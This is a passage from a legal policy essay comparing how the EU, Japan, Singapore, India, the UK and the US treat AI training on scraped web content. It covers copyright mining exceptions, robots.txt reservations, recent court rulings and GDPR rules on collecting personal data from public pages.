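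The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of the research exception. The court counted making a dataset as research because others could later use it to gain knowledge, according to the passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024). The judges didn't have to decide whether Article 4 also applied, but they thought Bigstock's terms were probably a valid reservation. They thought it would be contradictory to let developers use the exception to build software that understands language without requiring them to use such software to read a refusal.

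Kneschke also lost his appeal, in December 2025, but the Higher Regional Court disagreed with the lower court about the reservation. It held that both exceptions protected LAION because a refusal in ordinary language wasn't machine-readable at the time of the download, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The court said that mining software must be able to act on a reservation automatically. Kneschke hadn't shown that software could do this in the second half of 2021, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025).

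Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls this the first substantive ruling on machine-readable reservations in an AI case. The ruling isn't final, because the court allowed a further appeal. The summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. That court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

Courts elsewhere in the EU have disagreed too. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam required that a reservation be one automated systems could detect and process in practice. In October 2025 a Danish court held that a ban on scraping in a web page's data policy could be enough, which comes close to treating anything online as machine-readable. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* notes that neither case was about AI training.

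In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, took a position between these rulings. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar considers robots.txt a common way to reserve rights and also mentions Google-Extended. He thinks even a website's terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

If the courts adopt that test, the answer will depend on when the copying happened. Kneschke lost partly because of the limits of software in 2021, and language models have since become good enough at reading terms that Imperial and colleagues relied on one to find scraping bans. The remaining objection is that terms cost more to check than a robots.txt file, which has a fixed format and address, because they can be anywhere on a site and run to many pages. A large developer could afford to have a model read the terms of every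 site it crawls, but the new company might not.

The news site doesn't need to rely on its terms, because its robots.txt file disallows every crawler it doesn't name. The new company could argue that this line refuses crawling but not mining. It could cite the training signal that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October, under which a general "disallow" doesn't count as a refusal of training (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*). But that signal is a draft technical standard and doesn't bind European judges, and a site that tells a crawler to stay away can hardly mean that the crawler may take its articles for analysis. If a court read the line as refusing mining too, the company would infringe copyright by copying the article for training. The same robots.txt instruction had no such effect in Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI in New York.

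### What the AI Act adds

A reservation is hard to enforce when nobody outside a company knows what it trained on. The EU's 2024 AI Act therefore requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations. CEPIC's *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* traces this duty to Article 53(1)(c) of the Act. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the company did its training, so a developer that trains a model in Japan must still comply if it supplies the model in the EU.

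Companies must also publish a summary of their training data. Szpunar suggests that owners use these summaries to check whether developers respected the owners' reservations, but the official template requires companies to list only the top 10% of scraped domains by volume, and small companies can list fewer. A local news site would often be missing from the list even if a developer had copied the whole site.

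A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it promise to follow robots.txt and other widely adopted protocols that the industry and copyright owners generally agree on. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. If the new company trained a general-purpose model and sold it in Europe, the Act's duties would apply whether or not it signed.

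The European Commission has been trying to draw up a list of the agreed protocols, which it plans to review at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Participants at its first workshop, in June 2026, disagreed so widely that the Commission postponed the second.

Developers have practical objections to some of the candidates. *Copyright & AI* (de Champris, 2026), written for a technology industry project, argues that none of the seven solutions under discussion is fit for purpose. De Champris argues that one, from French publishers, would duplicate robots.txt. Another puts the refusal in each file's metadata, which other people can alter and websites routinely remove. De Champris would leave the matter to international standards bodies and improve robots.txt.

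That would suit the news site, which controls its own server. It wouldn't help a photographer like Kneschke, who can't edit robots.txt on other people's sites where his pictures appear. A feasibility study for the Commission looked instead at a central registry of refusals, combined with technology that recognises renamed or reformatted copies of a work (Pinsent Masons summarises the study). A registry could cover copies on other people's sites, but developers would have to check billions of files against it.

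### Songs that ChatGPT remembered

Even without a reservation, Article 4 may not cover everything that happens in training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts.

According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judges divided making and using a model into three stages: collecting material and converting it into a readable format, training the model on it, and using the trained model. The mining exception can cover copies made for analysis. But the court thought that lyrics stored in a finished model no longer served any analysis, so the exception didn't apply to them. The ruling was open to appeal.

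A week earlier, a British judge had reached a different conclusion in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that an image model which didn't store copies of pictures wasn't itself an infringing copy. The facts differed, since the German court was satisfied that the model still contained the lyrics. The Munich ruling gives the new company a practical reason to remove duplicate texts before training and to test what the model can reproduce. A model is more likely to memorise a song that appears on thousands of sites than one local news article.

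### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian publisher Like Company says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in its chatbot's answers. The publisher relies on a right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, separate from the copyright in the articles. A Budapest court referred the case to the Court of Justice in April 2025 and the judges heard it in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

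Like Company's example is a 2023 article on its site, which reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and criticism of the project, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

In his opinion of 3 November in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. Nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and Szpunar doesn't think training is an "online use" of a press publication. But he adds that Article 4 generally allows training, as long as developers have lawful access and respect reservations. He warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. The opinion is still the most authoritative statement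 so far that "text and data mining" includes training a generative model. Many creators dispute this, because legislators agreed on the exception before chatbots existed.

The opinion is stricter about live retrieval. A chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question can infringe the publisher's right in either of two ways:

- It gets the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or a technical block on scraping.
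- Its answer reuses the article's wording or presentation so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) explains that the right protects a publisher's investment without giving it a monopoly on the news, so anyone can still report the facts. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. According to Rijo, Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably didn't infringe, but he rejected Google's argument that publishers of free articles implicitly license chatbots to reuse them.

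If the Court follows this advice, the new company could offer an assistant that reads the open article and reports the facts in its own words. But if it disguised its crawler to get past the site's filter, even a careful answer could be unlawful. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December. In *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026), the law professor João Pedro Quintais notes that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending before the same court. Quintais helped draft a paper in which the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, urged the Court to avoid broad conclusions because the facts are so uncertain.

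### Objections to the EU's opt-out

Copyright owners complain that an opt-out puts the burden on them. They have to learn how to refuse, in a format that might change, and refusing now does nothing about models already trained. Those who don't refuse get nothing. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, adds in *Key Issues* (2026) that developers don't respect existing tools such as robots.txt, and that it is hard to determine a work's copyright status or comply with so many reservation methods. It wants a common standard, an EU registry, and broader protection for research and other public-interest uses, which suffer when a site refuses everybody.

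*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out as a workable compromise between requiring a licence for every work and allowing unrestricted mining. Biga admits that no rule can maximise both developers' access to data and owners' income, and argues that copyright still protects owners when a trained model produces something too close to their work. That protection is of some use to a songwriter whose lyrics appear in a chatbot's answers, but of much less use to a newspaper, because on Szpunar's test a chatbot may repeat the facts in an article, and many readers want only the facts.

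Large publishers can opt out and then sell developers a licence. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that most of the people whose work developers use will never be paid this way, because the biggest developers make deals with the biggest owners. Stricter opt-outs would make data harder to get, and broader exceptions would leave creators unpaid. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, therefore proposes collective payments tied to model training. The French developer Mistral has also called for a European levy.

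The European Parliament voted in March 2026 for new rules to protect creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026). The Parliament can't propose such a law itself, but the Commission can. The Commission's consultation on topics including AI and copyright ran until 3 November (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)). The Commission does not appear to have proposed changes to Articles 3 and 4 since.

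### Japan asks why the developer copied

Japan's Article 30-4, in force since January 2019, has no opt-out. It lets anyone use a work in any way necessary for a purpose other than "enjoying" the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Extracting statistical patterns from a million articles qualifies because, unlike reading them, it isn't enjoyment in this sense. The provision names data analysis as an example and covers commercial companies.

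The exception doesn't apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests. In March 2024 an advisory body of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government agency responsible for copyright, published its understanding of how these rules apply to AI:

- Training a model so that it will imitate the creative expression in particular works also serves enjoyment, so Article 30-4 doesn't cover it.
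- An owner can't prevent training merely by objecting to it.
- Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis would unreasonably harm the owner.
- Evading a site's technical measures against AI crawlers may do the same, if there are signs that the owner plans to sell the site's contents as a database for analysis.

The last point gives the news site an indirect way to refuse. With a "disallow" line alone, the site would only be stating an objection. If it also sold developers a feed of its articles, it could cite those sales to argue that the new company's crawling damaged a real market. A publisher that sold no such feed would have a weaker case.

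Japan has a separate exception for search, Article 47-5, which allows search services to show small parts of works alongside their results, but only if they leave out pages whose owners have refused collection. The regulations name robots.txt as a way to refuse. A Japanese search engine may therefore have to respect robots.txt when a company training a model can often ignore it, even though the search engine is the one that sends readers to the site.

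Live retrieval has already led to lawsuits in Japan, where three of the largest newspapers, *Yomiuri*, *Nikkei* and *Asahi*, sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 for copying their articles to answer users' questions. Article 30-4 probably doesn't cover such answers if users read them for the newspapers' own expression. Japanese publishers have also pressed the government to require consent for all AI uses. They object that the law makes them prove harm after a developer already has their articles.

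### Singapore voids the contract ban

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 comes closest to both permitting copying and overriding contracts that forbid it. Section 244 allows copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program. The Act's illustration is training an image-recognition program. The exception covers commercial uses, and copyright owners can't opt out of it.

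To qualify, a company must have lawful access to the material and use its copy only for analysis. It generally can't copy from a source that it knows to be infringing, and it can't share copies except to let others verify its results or collaborate on research. The limit on sharing is a problem for organisations like Common Crawl, which collect pages once for many users to analyse. It also means that twenty AI companies might each have to crawl the news site separately.

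Under section 187, a contract term is void so far as it excludes or restricts this kind of copying. Without that rule, a site could block the exception through its terms of use. In the Act's own example, someone who breaks a database's terms of use normally lacks lawful access, but a court has to disregard any term that section 187 makes void. If the news site's terms said "no scraping for AI training", the new company could ignore that term without losing the exception. But someone who gets around a paywall lacks lawful access under the Act. It is less clear how a court would treat a bot filter on a page that people can read for free.

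Singapore's model gives developers the most certainty and, for the same reason, gives publishers the least control once a page is open. Publishers there can charge everyone for access or block crawlers, but they can't publish free articles and reserve only the training rights. A newspaper that wants to sell those rights may put its articles behind a paywall, and ordinary readers would then have to pay too.

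### India proposes a licence without a veto

An Indian government committee rejected both the opt-out and free mining. In December 2025 it published a working paper that proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. The committee belongs to the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which is responsible for copyright. Its scheme would work like this:

1. A developer trains on any works to which it has lawful access, without asking the owners.
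2. Once it earns money from the model, it pays a percentage of its revenue as a royalty. A government-appointed committee sets the rate.
3. A single non-profit body collects the royalties and divides them among organisations that represent different kinds of creators.
4. Those organisations pay creators who have registered their works, including people who aren't members.

The committee thought an opt-out would fail small creators, who often don't know that developers use their work and have no power to bargain. It also wanted developers to have the widest possible range of Indian material.

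In a hypothetical example with a 1% royalty divided equally among 50 million registered works, the new company would pay $50,000 on annual revenue of $5 million, or a tenth of a cent per work. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100 million, or $2 per work. Newcomers would therefore pay little, and creators' income from the scheme would depend almost entirely on a few large companies. A fairer division would account for how much each work contributed to a model, but nobody can yet measure that reliably for millions of works.

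Copyright owners object to losing control. A newspaper couldn't keep its reporting out of a competitor's product, and the official rate might be lower than what it could negotiate. *The New York Times* negotiated a large fee from Amazon, though few publishers could expect such an offer.

Developers object to the payment, and Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented from the committee's proposal and asked for a mining exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. A royalty on revenue also reflects use only crudely, because a developer that trained mostly on its own data might pay as much as one that copied every newspaper in the country.

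The government extended its consultation on the paper until February 2026. The licence does not appear to have become law by early December.

The EU would have trouble copying this model for press publications. In an opinion of 19 November 2026 on a Belgian law about payments to publishers, Advocate General Szpunar wrote that a publisher must remain able to refuse the use of its publication or allow it free of charge (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). That requirement might not prevent a compulsory licence for training, because Szpunar doesn't regard training as an online use of a press publication. Live retrieval is such a use, so a licence for it that publishers couldn't refuse would conflict with his opinion.

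### Britain drops its preferred option

Britain's 2014 exception for non-commercial research overrides contract terms that forbid the analysis. The new company can't use it, because its purpose is commercial.

In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception that would have let companies train AI on any work whose owner hadn't opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned against it. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who answered through its online form, 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan.

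Members of the House of Lords tried to add transparency duties for AI developers to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government resisted, but accepted a duty to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. In the report, published on 18 March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, having previously favoured an exception with an opt-out. It decided to gather more evidence and watch how the licensing market developed before changing the law. It does not appear to have introduced a bill on AI training since.

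Copyright owners could count that as a victory, since commercial training in Britain still needs permission unless some other exception applies. It may not earn them much, because developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images had to drop its main claim against Stability AI over training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. Developers can correctly reply that the current law drives their work abroad without paying British creators, but an exception wouldn't pay those creators either.

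### Permission to copy without a duty to serve

The table compares the exceptions and India's proposal. It assumes that the person mining has lawful access to the work.

| Regime | Who may mine? | For what purpose? | Can owners refuse? | Can contracts forbid it? | Is anyone paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research and cultural heritage institutions | Scientific research | No | No | No |
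| EU, Article 4 | Anyone | Any | Yes, by a machine-readable reservation | Yes | Only if an owner refuses and then sells a licence |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Any use that isn't for enjoying the work | Not by objecting alone | Unsettled | No |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone | Computational data analysis | No | No | No |
| India, proposed licence | AI developers | Training | No | Unclear | Yes, from developers' revenue |
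| UK, 2014 exception | Anyone | Non-commercial research | No | No | No |

A "no" in the fourth column means that an owner can't forbid the copying. But none of these regimes requires a site to answer a crawler's requests, so the news site could block the new company in Singapore just as it could in New York. Article 3 expressly lets copyright owners take measures to protect the security and integrity of their networks.

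The nearest thing to a duty is in the EU directive's rules on technical protection. Member states must make sure that people entitled to mine a work they already have legal access to can do so even if a digital lock blocks them. For example, if a university subscribes to a journal whose files can't be copied, and the publisher doesn't voluntarily offer a solution, the state must make one available. A university shut out by the news site's bot filter might argue that the filter is a lock and that it has legal access because anyone can read the article. No court appears to have accepted that argument. Even if one did, the new company could use it only where the news site had made no valid reservation, and this site's robots.txt file probably contains one.

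## Personal data on public pages

When a company scrapes a news article, a copyright exception protects it against claims by the article's owner, but not by the people whose personal data the article contains. An article about damp in council flats might name the mayor, describe a tenant's asthma and include comments signed with readers' full names. In the EU, the company needs a legal basis to collect any information that relates to an identifiable person, even if anyone can read it for free. Most US states have no such requirement.

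### Why publication does not end protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person and has no general exception for information that is already public. The EU's Court of Justice rejected such an exception in 2008, under the law that preceded the GDPR, because it would have deprived that law of most of its effect. In that case, a Finnish company had taken public tax records, published the incomes of about 1.2 million people and supplied them for a text-message service. The Court held that data protection law applied even to material the media had already published.

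A news site has more freedom than a company that scrapes it to train a model, because EU countries exempt journalism from many GDPR duties. The exemption helps a newspaper name people who don't want to be named. The company isn't doing journalism, so it can't rely on the exemption just because it copied a newspaper.

The most detailed official guidance on scraping is still a draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted it for consultation on 7 July 2026. It covers private companies that scrape pages to train generative AI or that train on data others have scraped. It doesn't cover search indexing, though the GDPR still applies to it.

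A company is still responsible when it hires someone else to scrape. If the contractor follows the company's instructions about which sources to scrape and what data to collect, the company will generally be the "controller", the organisation responsible for the processing. If the company buys a finished dataset, the seller is responsible for the scraping and the company for its own use of the data.

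### Why consent rarely works

Consent is the best known of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. The company has no contact with the tenant or the commenters, so it can't realistically ask them for it. Posting a comment on an open page isn't consent to every later use of it. The EDPB adds that a missing robots.txt file isn't consent either.

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a further reason against relying on consent. People must be able to withdraw consent, but removing one person's data from a trained model may mean retraining it at great expense. The ICO's December 2024 position, *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, also rules out the four bases that depend on a contract, a legal obligation, saving a life or a public task, which leaves legitimate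 interests as the only remaining basis.

### The three-part test

To rely on legitimate interests, the company must pass all three parts of a test.

**The developer must have a legitimate interest** that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts building a chatbot to assist users as a possible example, so most developers should meet this requirement. The ICO warns developers not to assume that a model benefits society just because it is innovative.

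**Collecting the data must be necessary.** The company fails this test if a less intrusive method would work equally well, such as scraping fewer sites, replacing names with placeholders or using artificial data. The ICO first thought that most generative AI training needed scraped data, but publishers and other creative businesses challenged this in its consultation. It now expects developers to explain why they can't use another source, such as data that publishers collect directly from people and license openly. Licensing news articles wouldn't solve the privacy problem by itself, because the articles would still contain the information about the tenant's asthma.

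**People's interests must not outweigh the company's.** Regulators weigh how private the data are, how many people they concern, what those people could reasonably expect and what could happen to them. The EDPB worries that people will censor themselves if they think anything they post might end up in a model, and that a developer can't easily delete their data after training. A company can strengthen its case with safeguards the law doesn't already require, such as letting people object before collection starts.

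The EDPB illustrates the balancing, and the related duty to notify people, with contrasting examples.

| Issue | Example that favours the scraper | Example that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| What people expect | An open platform has no ban on scraping and tells users that it may happen | A platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs, and states that nobody may use its users' data to develop AI |
| Overall balance | A text developer uses only open content that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright refusals, limits memorisation and names its sources | A developer of a voice generator collects public recordings and takes no extra precautions |
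| Telling people individually | Posts go back 20 years, carry no direct identifiers and may concern millions of people | A closed group has 5,000 members with names and email addresses, and the posts are from the last two years |

The favourable text example fits a blog much better than a newspaper, because the commenters made their own words public, while a journalist made the tenant's illness public. The new company would also fall outside the example if the news site's robots.txt file counted as a copyright refusal. The company could still pass the test, but it would have to justify its collection on the facts of its own case.

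### How much robots.txt should count

Under data minimisation, the rule against collecting more personal data than necessary, the EDPB says in its draft that companies "should" exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or similar measures. Read literally, that would remove the whole news site from the company's list. In the balancing test, such measures are only one factor. People have less reason to expect scraping if they know that the site uses them.

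That condition matters because a commenter who has read "we do not allow AI training on your comments" has good reason to expect that it won't happen. The tenant has probably never heard of robots.txt, and the publisher may have written the file to protect its licensing income, so its "disallow" line is weak evidence of what the tenant expected.

Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, has criticized both parts of the draft. Its chief legal officer, Hinfey (2026), objects in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that the EDPB would turn robots.txt, a voluntary file, into a legal barrier. The file can't distinguish personal data from other content, and platforms write it, not the people whose data they hold. Someone may post on a social network to reach everyone, and the platform may then adopt a no-AI policy. Hinfey also argues that the presence of a file can't count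 as a prohibition if its absence doesn't count as consent.

Hinfey's best point is that a dominant platform could edit one text file to weaken its rivals' legal basis, then train on the same posts itself or license them to a chosen partner. The news site in the example already favours Google in much this way. Hinfey would judge scrapers by how they protect people, especially whether they anonymise data.

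But people's expectations depend partly on what sites tell them and do. If a platform promises to keep scrapers out, its users may post things they would otherwise keep private, even though they never edited its robots.txt file. Hinfey's comparison with consent also fails, because under the GDPR the scraper has to justify its collection. A site's signal against scraping can be evidence against that justification without ruling out collection by itself.

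This reply supports the balancing test but not the instruction to exclude every site that refuses. The EDPB could fix the draft by giving most weight to refusals that a site has explained to the people concerned, and little to a "disallow" line without such an explanation. A company would then have to respect the promise to commenters, but a publisher's commercial preference wouldn't decide a privacy question.

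### Telling people what the company collected

A company that gets someone's personal data from another source normally has to tell that person. It may skip individual notices if sending them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says companies shouldn't routinely rely on this exception outside archiving, research and statistics, but its 20-year example shows that a large AI dataset can qualify.

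The company must then publish the information instead. Its notice must cover the kinds of data, the purposes, the legal basis, people's rights, the sources and details of the crawler. If a complete list of sources would take too much effort, the company should list as many as it can and explain what is missing. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of web addresses with collection dates. Such a list would go well beyond the AI Act's template and give the tenant a better chance of finding the local news site.

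A list helps only people who think to look for it. The ICO calls scraping for AI "invisible processing" and said in 2024 that many developers weren't meeting their basic duty to explain it. People who don't know that a company has their data can't object, and this also makes it harder for the company to pass the balancing test.

### Asthma, politics and other sensitive data

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Processing such data is unlawful unless a specific exception applies, and a legitimate interest isn't enough. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. It would probably cover the mayor's campaign speeches. It might cover the tenant's asthma if the tenant described it to a reporter for publication, but not if a neighbour did.

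A crawler can't detect personal data on a page before fetching it, and filters applied afterwards miss some of it. If 50,000 of a million articles mention somebody's health, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 500 in the training set.

The EDPB looks for a way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling about Google's search engine. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice Google had to consider people's requests to remove links, but didn't have to check every page in advance. The EDPB thinks AI developers may sometimes rely on the same reasoning, under four conditions:

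1. The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
2. The developer collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying not to.
3. It is difficult or impossible to know in advance whether the data include any.
4. The developer takes effective measures to prevent their spread.

The measures require the developer to filter before collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them, test whether people can extract them from the model, and keep monitoring the model's answers. If the tenant made a plausible request, the developer would have to delete the passage about asthma from its dataset.

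The comparison with a search engine is the weak point, because Google can remove a link without changing the rest of its index, but nobody can yet reliably remove one fact from a trained model. The nearest substitute is a filter on the model's answers, which hides the fact without deleting it. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law firm blog Privacy World, credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it. But it says the EDPB's requirements don't always reflect those limits.

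British guidance is stricter about unintended collection. The ICO's 2024 position was that data about someone's health are sensitive whether or not the developer meant to collect them. *Mind the gap* (Jameson, October 2026), which compares the two regulators, calls this a known problem without a solution. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments to its digital laws, may provide one. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026), it would create an explicit legal basis for leftover sensitive data, subject to strong safeguards.

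### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB does not appear to have published a final version by early December. In mid-November its consultation page still had only the July draft and a short summary. The EDPB's consultation on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act closed on 31 October 2025, and its report on the 33 responses came out the following September (EDPB, 2026). At a similar pace, the final scraping guidelines would come out in autumn 2027.

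One practitioner, writing in the IAPP's *Thought for the week* (2026), expected small clarifications but no major change of structure. The EDPB faces pressure from both sides. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, told it that scraping for AI training can almost never be lawful. EPIC also objected that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape data without initially intending it for AI. That gap is serious because a broker could collect the tenant's details and later sell them to a developer, when it would be too late for many of the recommended precautions.

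### What national regulators have done

The French regulator, the CNIL, published advice in June 2025 that resembles the EDPB's draft. It doesn't consider scraping unlawful in itself and accepts legitimate interests as a possible legal basis. It expects developers to set precise criteria before collecting data, delete irrelevant data promptly and exclude sites that clearly refuse scraping through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. It also suggests avoiding some sources by default, such as health forums, and letting people object in advance.

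The CNIL has enforced similar principles against a smaller scraper. KASPR, a French company, sold a browser extension that gave recruiters and salespeople the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. Its database held about 160 million contacts. KASPR had collected details even from people who had chosen to show them only to their LinkedIn connections. In December 2024 the CNIL fined it €240,000 for this and for failures over notice, storage periods and access requests. It also ordered KASPR to stop collecting details that people had restricted.

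The KASPR case supports giving weight to people's expectations about their data, but the people affected had chosen their own visibility settings, whereas people named on a website generally don't choose what its robots.txt file says. The details KASPR collected also weren't open to every visitor, so a right limited to public web data wouldn't have protected the company.

The ICO has mostly used persuasion. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the regulator wants developers to have a lawful basis, meaningful transparency, ways for people to exercise their rights, and safeguards that materially reduce risk. The ICO had been supervising an eleventh company, xAI, but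 paused that work when it opened a formal investigation into the Grok chatbot.

These commitments don't show that the companies now comply. As Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, the ICO thinks current training practices still make compliance difficult and has taken the problem to the government.

European regulators find it harder to enforce data protection law against scrapers based outside Europe. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in September 2024 over its face-recognition database. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

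### The American exemption

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and the states that have passed one usually exempt publicly available information. California's exemption covers information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public, as well as information from widely distributed media. The new company could probably treat both the comments and the tenant's asthma as exempt in California. Some narrower laws have no such exemption. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, lets people sue over face scans made from public photos, and Clearview settled a large group of such claims.

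The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that exempting public information from privacy law is a mistake. They think a fact can still be private even if other people can see it. People rely on facts about them being scattered and hard to find, and a scraper removes that protection by collecting them in one place. A comment about damp, a photo from a school fair and a running club's results may each be harmless, but together they can reveal where someone lives and when they are out.

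American law has occasionally accepted this idea. In 1989 the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a compiled criminal record from a journalist, even though much of the information was available in courthouses around the country. The Court saw a real difference between records that someone could find with effort and a summary in a single file.

Solove and Hartzog argue that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent, transparency and limits on reuse. They would still allow it where it serves the public interest and the scraper protects the people concerned, because search engines, archives and researchers need it.

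The exemption has a sensible purpose, since nobody should need a legal basis to repeat what the mayor said in public. A privacy law that restricted such speech could also violate the First Amendment. But these reasons support protecting reporting and discussion more than they support exempting a database of everyone's comments. Solove and Hartzog are right that the exemption is too broad, though "the public interest" would need a much tighter definition before a small company could rely on it.

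### What an access right would have to say

An EU law couldn't simply exempt crawlers from data protection, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees it, but it could specify how crawling rules and data protection rules apply together. The EU has begun to do this for Google's duty to share search data. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), told the European Commission in May that Google must anonymise the people who typed the searches, but that the GDPR "remains fully applicable" to other people who appear in the data. If someone searches for the tenant by name, that name is still in the dataset. Talus also welcomed treating Google and each recipient as separate controllers with their own duties.

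A liability shield, a contract override or a permission to copy needs little more than a clause preserving the GDPR, like the one in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. A duty to serve or an equal-access duty needs more, because it forces a site to hand over other people's data. To be lawful, it would probably have to settle these points:

- **Legal basis.** The site could rely on its legal obligation to answer the crawler, if the law defined that obligation clearly and kept it proportionate. The company would have a right to collect and no obligation to do so, so it would still need to pass the legitimate interest test.
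- **Refusals that protect people.** The site should be able to withhold pages such as a patients' forum and keep promises it has made to its users. The law should also specify that a purely commercial "disallow" line doesn't count as opposition from the people on the page. Otherwise one law would let the company in while the EDPB's guidelines told it to stay out.
- **Hidden data.** The EDPB suggests leaving out personal data that a site sends to scrapers but doesn't show to ordinary users. An equal-access duty shouldn't entitle the company to such data merely because Google gets them.
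- **Deletion.** If a commenter deletes a comment, the site needs a way to tell crawlers, and their operators should remove it from their indexes and from any dataset they haven't yet used for training.

The main clause could be short:

> *Illustration:* A right of access under this Act is not a legal basis for processing personal data. The operator of a crawler is the controller of the data the crawler collects.

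Under such a law, the company could fetch the article and index the mayor's statements. Before training a model, it would have to try to filter out the mention of the tenant's asthma. It would probably also have to leave out the comments if the news site had promised commenters that nobody would train on what they wrote.
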